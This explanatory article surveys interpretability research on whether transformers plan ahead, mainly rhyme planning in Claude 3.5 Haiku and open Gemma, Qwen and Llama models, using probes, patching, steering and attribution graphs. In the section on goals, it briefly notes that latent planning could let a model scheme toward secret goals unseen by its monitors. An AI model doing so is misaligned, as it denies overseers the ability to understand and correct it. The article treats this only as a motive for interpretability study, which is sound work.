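# Internal planning in transformers, and how plans relate to goals

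## What is a plan inside a transformer, and how does it differ from a goal?

A neural network plans internally when it selects a later output before producing the steps that lead to it, and this early selection shapes those steps. Researchers also call this latent or implicit planning, to distinguish it from the plans that chatbots write out in words. Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. The evidence comes from interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes between input and output.

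Much of this research goes back to a rhyming couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme and make sense, but a language model writes only one word at a time. The model could improvise, writing six plausible words and choosing a rhyme only when the last word is due. Or it could plan, meaning that something inside it already represents "rabbit" before it writes "His", and the first six words lead up to that rhyme. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so finding out which one the model used requires looking inside it.

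### Where a transformer could keep a word it has not yet written

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. The line break at the end of the first line is a token too, and it matters a good deal in what follows. For each token the model computes a long list of numbers, a vector, which at the start reflects little more than which token it is and where it stands. A stack of layers then works on that vector (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 of them). Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After L layers the stream at position i is simply a sum:

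$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the starting vector, and a and m are the contributions of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts. A final step, the unembedding, turns the finished vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

The feed-forward layer (many papers call it the MLP) works on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head takes a weighted mix of the residual streams at various positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the vectors at the line break don't change as the model writes the second line, and every word of that line can draw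 on them.

At the line break, the residual stream has room for a plan as well as what the model needs to predict the next word, "His". Elhage and colleagues put the stream's size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. They found that the directions through which tokens enter and leave the model take up a fairly small share of this space, and they think the stream often holds information about tokens other than the current one. A layer could add a "rabbit" component at the line break that has little effect on the prediction of "His", and attention heads could read it six words later.

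The transformer architecture allows a model to plan a rhyme in advance but doesn't require it to. The model can attend to the words "grab it" throughout the second line, so it can wait to retrieve the rhyme sound until it needs it.

### Forward and backward planning

Two definitions are in use. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms representations at earlier positions that encode properties of one or more later tokens. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. The paper calls planning successful when the early representations help cause the later tokens and the tokens in between make the later ones more likely. In the couplet, the model would represent something about "rabbit" at the end of the first line (forward planning), then use it to produce "like a starving",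 a phrase naturally followed by the name of an animal (backward planning).

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning in causal terms. Under their definition, a model given an input of n tokens does latent planning only if it has a representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions. For forward planning, the representation must cause the model to output t at position n + k, with k greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes first. For backward planning, the same representation must cause the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning one in which t fits properly.

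The backward condition rules out cases where a model works out an answer early and simply keeps it until it is due. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already have a representation of Austin by the time it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" two tokens later. The forward condition then holds. But the word in between, "is", would have come next whatever the capital of Texas was. No step on the way depended on the answer, so it would be strange to call this a plan.

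Hanna and Ameisen use "Someone who handles financial records is" as a test sentence. If the continuation is "an accountant", "an" is correct only because "accountant" follows. When a model chooses "an" for that reason, a later word determines an earlier one. This plan is arguably modest because it extends only one token ahead, but it has the structure that the Texas sentence lacks.

Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the backward condition is harder to measure, because some contexts fit only one word and others fit many. In their example, a model continues a story in which "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so even if the model had planned "fox" from the start of the sentence, we couldn't tell from the preceding words that it chose them to suit a fox. Maar and colleagues test for this influence by taking a finished second line, removing its last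 word and the whole first line, and having the model fill in the missing word. If the model produces the rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the prompt now requires it, the remaining words of the second line were leading to that rhyme.

The definitions also differ in how specific the early representation has to be. Maar and colleagues accept "properties" of the later token, and in their poetry experiments the property is mostly a rhyme family, such as words ending in "-ight". Hanna and Ameisen refer to a specific token or concept, though in poems they too look for features that represent a sound. Representing the sound "-ight" early narrows down the options for the line's last word without necessarily determining it.

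### Tools for looking inside, and what each can show

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had open models complete 1,000 couplets, recorded the residual stream at the line break, and trained a linear classifier to predict the rhyme word each model went on to write. They then tested it on 200 further couplets. When such a probe succeeds, information about the rhyme word is present at the line break in a form that a simple classifier can read. Ma and Rui also trained probes on ordinary text. When these probes predicted eight tokens ahead, about the distance to the rhyme word in the couplets, their accuracy fell to what word frequencies alone would give, so a probe would not succeed at that distance on just any text. But a probe cannot show that the network uses the information.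 Hanna and Ameisen give the examples of a model that always outputs the same token and one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict either model's outputs far ahead, though nobody would say that the model plans.

The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no training, and its output is an easily read ranking of words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to see how the model refines its answer from layer to layer. But the unembedding serves to turn a finished vector into the next token, so the lens can miss a plan for a word six tokens away if the plan lies in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. *MicroLens* (2026) lists refinements that correct for the differences between layers, such as the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each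 one. Like a probe, any lens only reads out activations, so a word near the top of the ranking may have no effect on what the model writes.

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with activations saved from another. For example, an experimenter might use one prompt whose first line ends in "fright" and another whose first line ends on a different sound. They run the model on the second prompt and save its activations, then run it on the first and overwrite the vector at one layer and position, such as the line break at layer 30, with the saved one. If the poem now ends on the second prompt's rhyme, information at that spot was driving the rhyme. Patching is better at locating this information than at identifying it, because it replaces the whole vector. The result would look the same whether the saved vector contained a particular word or only a sound. A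 failed patch is also ambiguous, because the model may hold the same information at another position that the experimenter left alone. Maar and colleagues suspect that in some models part of the rhyme information bypasses the line break and travels directly from the last word of the first line.

Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Maar and colleagues averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token near the end of a new first line. If the second line then ends on an "-ain" word, they argue, something at the early position must affect the later one. This is correct, but a model that improvises would respond in much the same way if the vector were added at the last word of the first line, because it would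 use the altered sound at that word when choosing a rhyme. Steering close to the rhyme word is also ambiguous, since it can produce the word directly. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found on four small open models that injected rhyme features had an effect only at the very end of the prompt, beside the word due next, which is compatible with improvisation. A steering result therefore means little without its position, and a strong vector may exceed anything the model produces by itself.

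Transcoders try to recover the "what". A transcoder is an auxiliary model that imitates a feed-forward layer, using a very large number of units of which only a few are active at once. With h for the input to the layer, it computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

and training pushes h̃′ towards the layer's true output while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and at the output words it raises, and a good one responds to a single recognisable thing, such as rabbits. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3, a family of open models, have 163,840 features per layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained a version that spans all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features in total.

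An attribution graph, drawn from the features, shows which features raised or lowered other features and the output on one particular input. For the couplet, it can trace "rabbit" back through the layers and across positions to whatever contributed to it. No other tool here gives such detailed hypotheses, and Lindsey and colleagues are careful to call them hypotheses. The graph describes a replacement model that only approximates the real one, with uninterpretable error nodes accounting for the difference. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To test a graph, they suppress or inject its features in the original model and check whether the output changes as predicted.

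All of these cautions depend on the difference between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses. Ma and Rui call a representation planning-compatible if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions, and they call a position a causally active planning site if patching it redirects the rhyme. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested (32 and 70 billion parameters), the line break was planning-compatible, but patching it changed almost nothing. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was the only one in which the poem's ending depended on the representation at the line break. One explanation they offer for the other models is that the line break attends strongly to the word before it and so picks up traces of that word's sound, which later computation doesn't use.

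Hanna and Ameisen got the same result when they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. For some of the models, a probe on the last token of the prompt could predict the animal fairly well. But when they replaced the activations at that token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases. They note that the choice may also have depended on information at other positions. Even so, the probe result alone was not enough to show that the models had planned the animal.

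### Target, constraint and preference

Suppose someone leaves the office to buy lunch and heads for the noodle bar on the corner. The noodle bar is her planned target, because she has it in mind before she gets there and it explains why she turned left at the door. She has half an hour and does not eat meat. These are constraints, which rule places out without picking one. The salad shop across the road satisfies them just as well, so she must have chosen the noodle bar for some other reason, such as wanting the cheapest lunch or disliking queues. That reason is her preference. A colleague following her on a map would know the target within a minute but not the preference, because either preference would take her down the same street that day. If the noodle bar raised its prices and was no longer the cheapest, she would go elsewhere if she wanted the cheapest lunch, but not if she was avoiding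 queues.

In the couplet, the last word should rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. "Rabbit" is the planned target, if the model has one. "Habit" also rhymes, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for both words active at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line suited to "habit" instead. They trace how the rhyme sound leads to the two candidates and how the candidates lead to the last word, but this leaves open why the model favored "rabbit". The reason may only be that rabbits and carrots often appear together in the training text. Or the model may favor concrete nouns, or animals, even in poems that don't mention carrots. Only the second explanation would involve a preference, meaning whatever in the network makes one possible target consistently win over others across situations.

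Researchers use the word "goal" in two senses, which blurs the distinction between plans and goals. When Maar and colleagues write of goal tokens, or Lindsey and colleagues of working backwards from goal states, they mean planned targets, such as a rhyme word. Hanna and Ameisen use the word differently when they give one reason for studying latent planning, which is that it could help a model to scheme, or work towards secret goals without alerting those who monitor it. A goal in this second sense would keep selecting targets from one task to the next. A model can have a planned target while it writes a single line and may still have no goal in the second sense.

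Finding the target might reveal what selected it if the network had a separate component that ranked the candidates, and if researchers could trace the path from the winner back to that component. The network might equally have no such component, and instead go straight from each context to a target through many learned associations. Someone who has found "rabbit" at the line break can predict how this line will end, but to predict what the model will do with a different first line, they would need to know why the target was "rabbit".

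## Does Claude 3.5 Haiku pick its rhyme before writing the line?

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks its rhyme before writing the line. They gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line about the carrot, let it write the most likely token at each step, and then traced what had caused it to end the second line with "rabbit". Important parts of the causal path ran through the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise, choosing "rabbit" only at the end of the line, where features for the rhyme sound and features for the sense of the sentence would both promote it. In that case, the path would have stayed near the end of the second line, except for a link back to the sound of "grab it".

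### Building the graph

The trail comes from an attribution graph, so the finding is only as good as the graph. The method has its own companion paper. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the imitated feed-forward output of that layer and of every later one. With x for the residual stream, z for the features and m̂ for the imitated output, the transcoder computes

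$$z^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{(\ell)}x^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad \hat{m}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{(\ell'\to\ell)}\,z^{(\ell')}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the version for Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features are active on an average token. The reconstruction has a normalised error of 21.7%.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often repeat a signal from layer to layer. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, and the merged graph leaves this out. If the model works that way, the shorter graph is wrong about how it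 reaches its answer.

The next step is to replace the output of the real feed-forward layers with the transcoder's output, which gives a replacement model. Errors add up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models for a small 18-layer research model, not Haiku, on prompts from which they had removed the easy cases. The best one chose the same next token as the original on 50% of these prompts.

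To study one prompt closely, they therefore build a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add a fixed correction, called an error node, for whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The local model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but only because the corrections force it to. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether it also produces that output in the same way by disturbing both models and comparing the results. In tests on the small model, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be identical), but became less similar over further layers.

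Freezing everything else makes the direct influence of one feature on another a matter of multiplication and addition. The edge from feature s to feature t, and the total input u that t receives, are

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad u_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where w adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a "rabbit" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to some later feature is 0.5, it supplies 1.5 of that feature's input. The raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An algorithm prunes it to roughly a tenth of its nodes, at the price of about 20% of the behaviour explained, and the researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. Grouping by hand leaves room for wishful reading. As a safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before they measured the effects of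 any intervention.

Two gaps remain regardless of the grouping. The first is that error nodes have no inputs, so tracing back through the graph stops at them. The second is that attention patterns are frozen, so the graph doesn't show why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but omits the key step, in which the head found it by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". They say that in many cases this makes the graphs essentially useless. In the couplet, the missing step is how the model retrieves the rhyme right after writing "starving". In open models, Hanna and Ameisen traced this step to features that mark the end of a line and direct attention to the rhyme.

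### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The graph for the carrot couplet begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there activate others for the rhyme sound, which Lindsey and colleagues label "eet/it/et". The sound features activate features for whole words that would fit, including "rabbit" and "habit", on the line break. Positive edges connect these line-break features to a group of "say rabbit" features at the last position before the rhyme in the second line. The "say rabbit" features raise the probability of the word, whereas the line-break features represent it without producing it.

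The full graph also contains features that promote words with an "ab" sound, which matches "grab", so the model is matching more than the final syllable. Another feature, late in the network, is active just before "rabbit" is due. It lowers the probability of "rabbit" and raises that of the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues often find such features just before a likely word. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

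The candidate rhymes' appearance on a line break is unsurprising. In the same study, features for harmful requests were often active on the line breaks between a user's message and the model's reply, and other researchers have found that models store information on commas and full stops. But this also means that "rabbit" could be a by-product of reading "carrot" and "grab it" rather than a plan.

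### Changing the word at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues first altered features at the line break and measured the probability of the last word. They suppressed the candidate words and the rhyme sound, and injected other words and sounds. The final word changed as the graph predicted. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended with "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" but left the rhyme features alone, and with "jaguar" when they suppressed the rhyme feature.

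The "jaguar" result is the more informative of the two. "Jaguar" fits the meaning of the line but doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so suppressing the sound removed the rhyme constraint and left the meaning more or less intact. Suppressing "rabbit" kept the constraint and changed the target word. The network seems to represent the constraint and the target separately enough that an experimenter can alter one without the other.

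The next experiment tested where in the couplet an intervention would change the rhyme. The researchers took a feature for "green" from a different poem. This feature is active on the word in many contexts, even when it is misspelt. They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened the "green" feature at one token at a time, moving along the couplet. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

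If the "green" feature simply made the model output "green", adding it right before the final word should have worked best, but it had no effect there. This result also counts against improvisation, in which the last few positions should matter most. However, Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed at their values from the undisturbed run during their interventions. If the poem experiment did the same, a "green" signal added in the middle of the line could reach the end only through heads that were already attending to that position. This could explain some of the lack of effect at the middle positions, but not at the last position, where no head has to carry the signal.

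The strength of the interventions is a bigger worry. To suppress a feature, Ameisen and colleagues often have to set it to a negative multiple of its original value, because setting it to zero changes too little. They often inject features at well above their usual activity. In another Haiku experiment, which turned a request for an antonym into one for a synonym, the output switched only at about four times the natural activation, and the researchers used six times. They also usually try several ranges of layers and keep the one with the largest effect.

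"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" argues that the interventions must be strong because the chosen features make up only part of the mechanism, and changes to them have to compensate for the rest. This is plausible, given how much the transcoder fails to reconstruct. But setting a feature to minus several times its normal value pushes the model away from "rabbit" harder than removing the plan would. The experiments therefore show that features at the line break can control the ending. The evidence that they did so at normal strength, without intervention, comes more from the attribution graph.

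The method also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and intervention. The researchers compute the altered feed-forward outputs once, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there. Up to that layer, if feature A directly excites feature B in the graph, suppressing A must weaken B. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the words the model writes, which the procedure does not guarantee.

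### From "rabbit" back to "like"

So far, "rabbit" could be an answer that the model works out early and stores until it is needed, like Austin in the sentence about Texas. To see whether it also affected the words before it, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, tracing back from "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The same "rabbit" features on the line break appeared in this graph, where they fed into a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". A comparison is an easy way to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model moved away from the comparison and towards a phrase that suited "habit".

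They then repeated the interventions and let the model write the whole second line, taking 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each final word came up. The structure of the lines changed as well as the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that could end on "habit", and when they injected "green", it wrote one that could end on "green".

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. No other experiment on Haiku's poems is as hard to explain without planning. If Haiku chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, tampering with the rhyme would disrupt the ending but would not make Haiku drop a comparison several words earlier.

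Still, the detailed evidence is narrow. The graph covers one intermediate word in one couplet, which was not chosen at random. Lindsey and colleagues say that they present cases where the method worked, a sample biased by what their tools can detect. They call these cases existence proofs, meaning that the mechanism operates somewhere in the model, and make no claim about how often. This is enough to show that a language model can do something, but not that it usually does.

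### Twenty-five other poems

The closest thing to a systematic test used a random sample of 25 poems. The researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tested both words on every poem, that is 35 of 50 lines.

In one published example, the model had originally followed a first line about moonlight with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both new lines lead up to their last word, but neither rhymes with "light" as the original did, so the injected target overrode the rhyme. In another poem, which opens with a bot named Claude, the injection produced "who tried to be helpful and green". This line also ends on the injected word, but nothing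 before it makes green a sensible thing for a bot to be. The 70% figure measures only whether a line ends on the right word, not whether the rest of the line leads up to it.

One of the listed successes doesn't end on the injected word. After a line about rain, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare". Either near-synonyms counted as successes, or the listed examples meet a looser standard than the count. "Hare" is similar to "rabbit" in meaning but not in sound, so the injection carried more than rhyme information.

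The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a word that the experimenters place at the line break. It doesn't measure how often the model plans a rhyme by itself. The study addresses that only in a footnote, where Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

They offer two explanations for the other half. The transcoder may have no feature for the word, or the model may not always plan. The first is easy to believe because even 30 million features don't cover every concept, and features are often narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them, but found none. A planned word could similarly be spread over several specialised features that nobody recognised, or be part of an error node.

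But the footnote is equally compatible with the second explanation. If the transcoder missed some plans, Haiku may plan nearly every couplet. If not, it improvises about half of them, and the carrot poem shows one of two methods that the model switches between. Researchers could help settle this by taking only poems whose final word is known to have a good feature, and counting how often that feature is active at the line break. Until someone does this, "about half" is best taken as the share of poems in which these tools detected a plan.

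### What outsiders could check

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights or its transcoder. Readers can browse the published graphs, but nobody outside the company can run the green experiment on a new poem, try weaker steering or examine the half of the poems where no plan turned up. This is a serious limitation because so much later work builds on the result.

The method itself has been adopted more widely. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released Circuit Tracer, an open library for making attribution graphs, which at first covered Gemma-2-2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and later Qwen3-4B. Goodfire, an interpretability company, rebuilt the cross-layer version for GPT-2. Larger models are harder to study this way because of the compute required. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter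 Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The transcoder used for Haiku had six times as many features.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report, jointly with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, that these replications reproduced many of the original findings, including the two-step route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They add that the behaviours found in small models are often less "exciting" than Haiku's, and that in many cases there are so many error nodes that they prevent the computation from being traced.

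Rhyme is one area where the small-model graphs look less tidy. To predict a word that rhymes with "bent", the models appear to combine a dedicated "-ent" feature with features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". The joint report leaves open whether the models rhyme by combining rough heuristics or whether the transcoder has split one clean feature into pieces. If the transcoder has split it, the "eet/it/et" group in the carrot graph may look neat partly because researchers grouped the features.

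None of this can show whether Haiku picks its rhyme first, because different models may write couplets differently. Hanna and Ameisen's graphs suggest that models do differ, since the open models they traced begin the second line with little planning and bring in the rhyme only near its end.

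## Do open models hold a planned rhyme, and where?

Most open models produce the rhyme using information at the last word of the first line. Only a few, all from Google's Gemma family, also rely much on information at the line break, where Haiku's candidate words appeared. The difference matters because a model can look back at "fright" for its sound without having decided yet whether its own line will end on "night" or "light".

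The evidence comes mainly from two studies whose methods require little enough compute to use on many models. Maar and colleagues relied on steering, and Ma and Rui compared probes with activation patching.

### Steering 23 models at one token

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They took most of them in two versions, a base model trained only to continue text and a version further trained to follow instructions. They chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these lines to build the steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. To move a poem from rhyme family A to family B, they computed

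$$s_{A\to B}^{(\ell,i)} = m\left(\frac{1}{|P_B|}\sum_{p\in P_B}x_i^{(\ell)}(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|P_A|}\sum_{p\in P_A}x_i^{(\ell)}(p)\right)$$

Here P is a family's set of training lines, x is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position i, and m is 1.5. Averaging over 85 lines should cancel most of the lines' content and leave the difference in rhyme. They added the vector at one token, either the last word or the line break, and let the model write the second line.

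For each pair of rhyme families, each model wrote 1,000 second lines, 50 for each test prompt. When steered, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced an ordinary rhyme without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly in any case. Unsteered, Gemma2 9B followed a first line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which departs from the unsteered line four words before the rhyme.

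These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the layer and position where steering worked best for each model and pair of rhyme families. They ruled out one trivial explanation, that words in a rhyme family share a final token and the vector just swaps that token. More than half of the rhyme words are single tokens in every model family, and the results barely changed when the researchers kept only test lines ending in single-token words.

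Jacopin repeated the procedure on three small models and found the comparison between models less reliable. The raw steering vector was about ten times as long in Gemma 2 2B as in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, so multiplying both by 1.5 may disturb the two networks to very different degrees. Some of this gap could reflect larger activations in Gemma. But when Jacopin matched the size of the disturbance, steering still had opposite effects, making Llama rhyme less and Gemma rhyme more. These findings weaken any ranking of the 23 models by how well they respond to steering, but they don't affect the basic result.

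Maar and colleagues then used their regeneration test to check whether the model had chosen the words before the rhyme to lead up to it. For a couplet that rhymed "brick" with "trick", the model was given only "And stood for years, enduring every" and had to complete the line. In all 23 models, the new last word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. They estimated chance from how often words from the other families appeared. When the original line had been written under steering, the new last word belonged to the steered rhyme family about as often.

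So the rhyme influences earlier words, but the test doesn't show how much earlier. A model that picked up the sound "-ain" shortly before the end and then wrote "sun and rain" would pass, because "sun and" is enough to produce "rain" again. To find the timing, the researchers compared the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering at every point in the line. They recorded where the most likely word first changed, and where the two sets of probabilities first differed by more than a fixed threshold. Larger models had more such points, but the position of the first one varied much less with size.

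Jim Maar reported on Manifund, a site that funds small research projects, that the computing for the experiments cost 600 to 800 dollars. This low cost makes the experiments easier to check than the work on Haiku.

### The last word or the line break

Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

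In the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues then looked for the components that carry the rhyme into the second line. They steered at the line break in layer 27 and stopped partway through the second line, at a point where the steered and unsteered versions were about to diverge. In the "brick" couplet, the model was choosing between "every trick" and "sun and rain". They then switched the steering off and changed only two attention heads, giving them the outputs they would have had under steering. If d is the score of the first word of the steered continuation minus that of the unsteered one, the share of the effect that the two heads recover is

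$$r = \frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

For "brick", steering raised d from −2.6 to 5.48. The two heads alone raised it to 4.61, recovering 89% of the effect. In the other three couplets, they recovered 59%, 66% and 93%, though in the 66% case the model still slightly preferred its original continuation. These percentages may not hold for the average line, because four couplets is a small sample and the researchers had picked points where steering made a large difference.

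The heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break from every position in the second line, but the information they carry over affects the prediction only at certain points, usually near the end. Feed-forward layers 30 to 39 then turn that information into particular words. This would be a sensible way to look up a sound when a rhyme is due, and it doesn't require the model to have chosen the word beforehand.

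Ma and Rui traced an earlier stage of the route in Gemma-3-27B, where the rhyme first reaches the line break. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, starting with probes. For each model, they compared a probe's accuracy at the line break with its accuracy at the first word of the second line, and took the largest gap across all layers. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap. The probe evidence alone suggests that large models in all three families start planning at the line break.

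Patching gave different results. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. The words in each pair mean nearly the same thing, so the main difference a patch can carry over is their sound. For each pair, they sampled 20 versions of the second line and counted how many used the other prompt's rhyme.

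In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but lost its effect around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at the same depth and peaked at 0.63 at layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because the position that controls the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no handoff. In both, patching the last word continued to work, and patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

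They also replaced a position's activations at all layers at once. Each figure in the table is the number of second lines, out of 100, that took on the other prompt's rhyme.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the models left out of the table exceeded 7% at the line break. When the researchers patched the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the model could still attend to the original last word, so the two positions indicated different rhymes. The model used the rhyme from the line break in two thirds of the samples.

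The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from only five prompt pairs. At layer 33, the success rate for single pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90, so another five pairs could easily give a different average. The contrast between models is more reliable. Ma and Rui checked it with a steering experiment that used ten rhyme families and 100 training lines per family, and again found the handoff in Gemma-3-27B but not in the other two large models. Steering at Gemma's line break produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40.

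Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui found them by ranking heads on how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Three of the five attend to almost nothing else. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three together had almost none, but patching all five changed the rhyme in 46% of lines.

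For a stricter test, Ma and Rui isolated the route from the last word to the line break. They changed only the last word's activations, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole vector at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. Adding more heads from the ranking didn't help, and with fifteen the rate fell to 32%.

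Patching shows that the model responds to a rhyme inserted at the line break, but Ma and Rui acknowledge that it might not read the rhyme from there without intervention. Patching the last word stops working after layer 30, which is good evidence that the model does read from the line break, because a model still reading the sound from the last word would have followed the change. But the line break isn't essential. When Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma3 27B's attention to either the line break or the last word alone, the model still rhymed and its lines still led up to the rhyme fairly well. Rhyming broke down only when they blocked both.

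It is unclear why so few models work this way. Size alone doesn't explain it, since the line break matters in Gemma2 9B but not in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Tokenisation alone doesn't seem to explain it either. Gemma's tokeniser keeps the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen's and Llama's merge them, and a separate token might be a convenient place to store a rhyme. But patching the separate line break token in Gemma-3-12B had no effect.

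Jacopin looked for the effect in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, with far more samples. The prompts were the first three lines of a poem and differed only in the last word of the third line. Replacing the line break's activations at every layer with those from the other poem gave the fourth line the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain. The activations at the line break did differ depending on the word before it. With the patch, the next line opened with the other poem's line-ending word 33 times, compared with 4 without it. So even this small model stores the word at the line break, and the stored word influences the start of the next line but not the rhyme.

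### A sound or a chosen word?

Most of the tested models seem to refer back to the first line's last word throughout the second line. They may therefore keep only the required rhyme sound available and not select a word until late in the line. Steering and patching can't rule this out, because both studies count any word with the right rhyme as a success.

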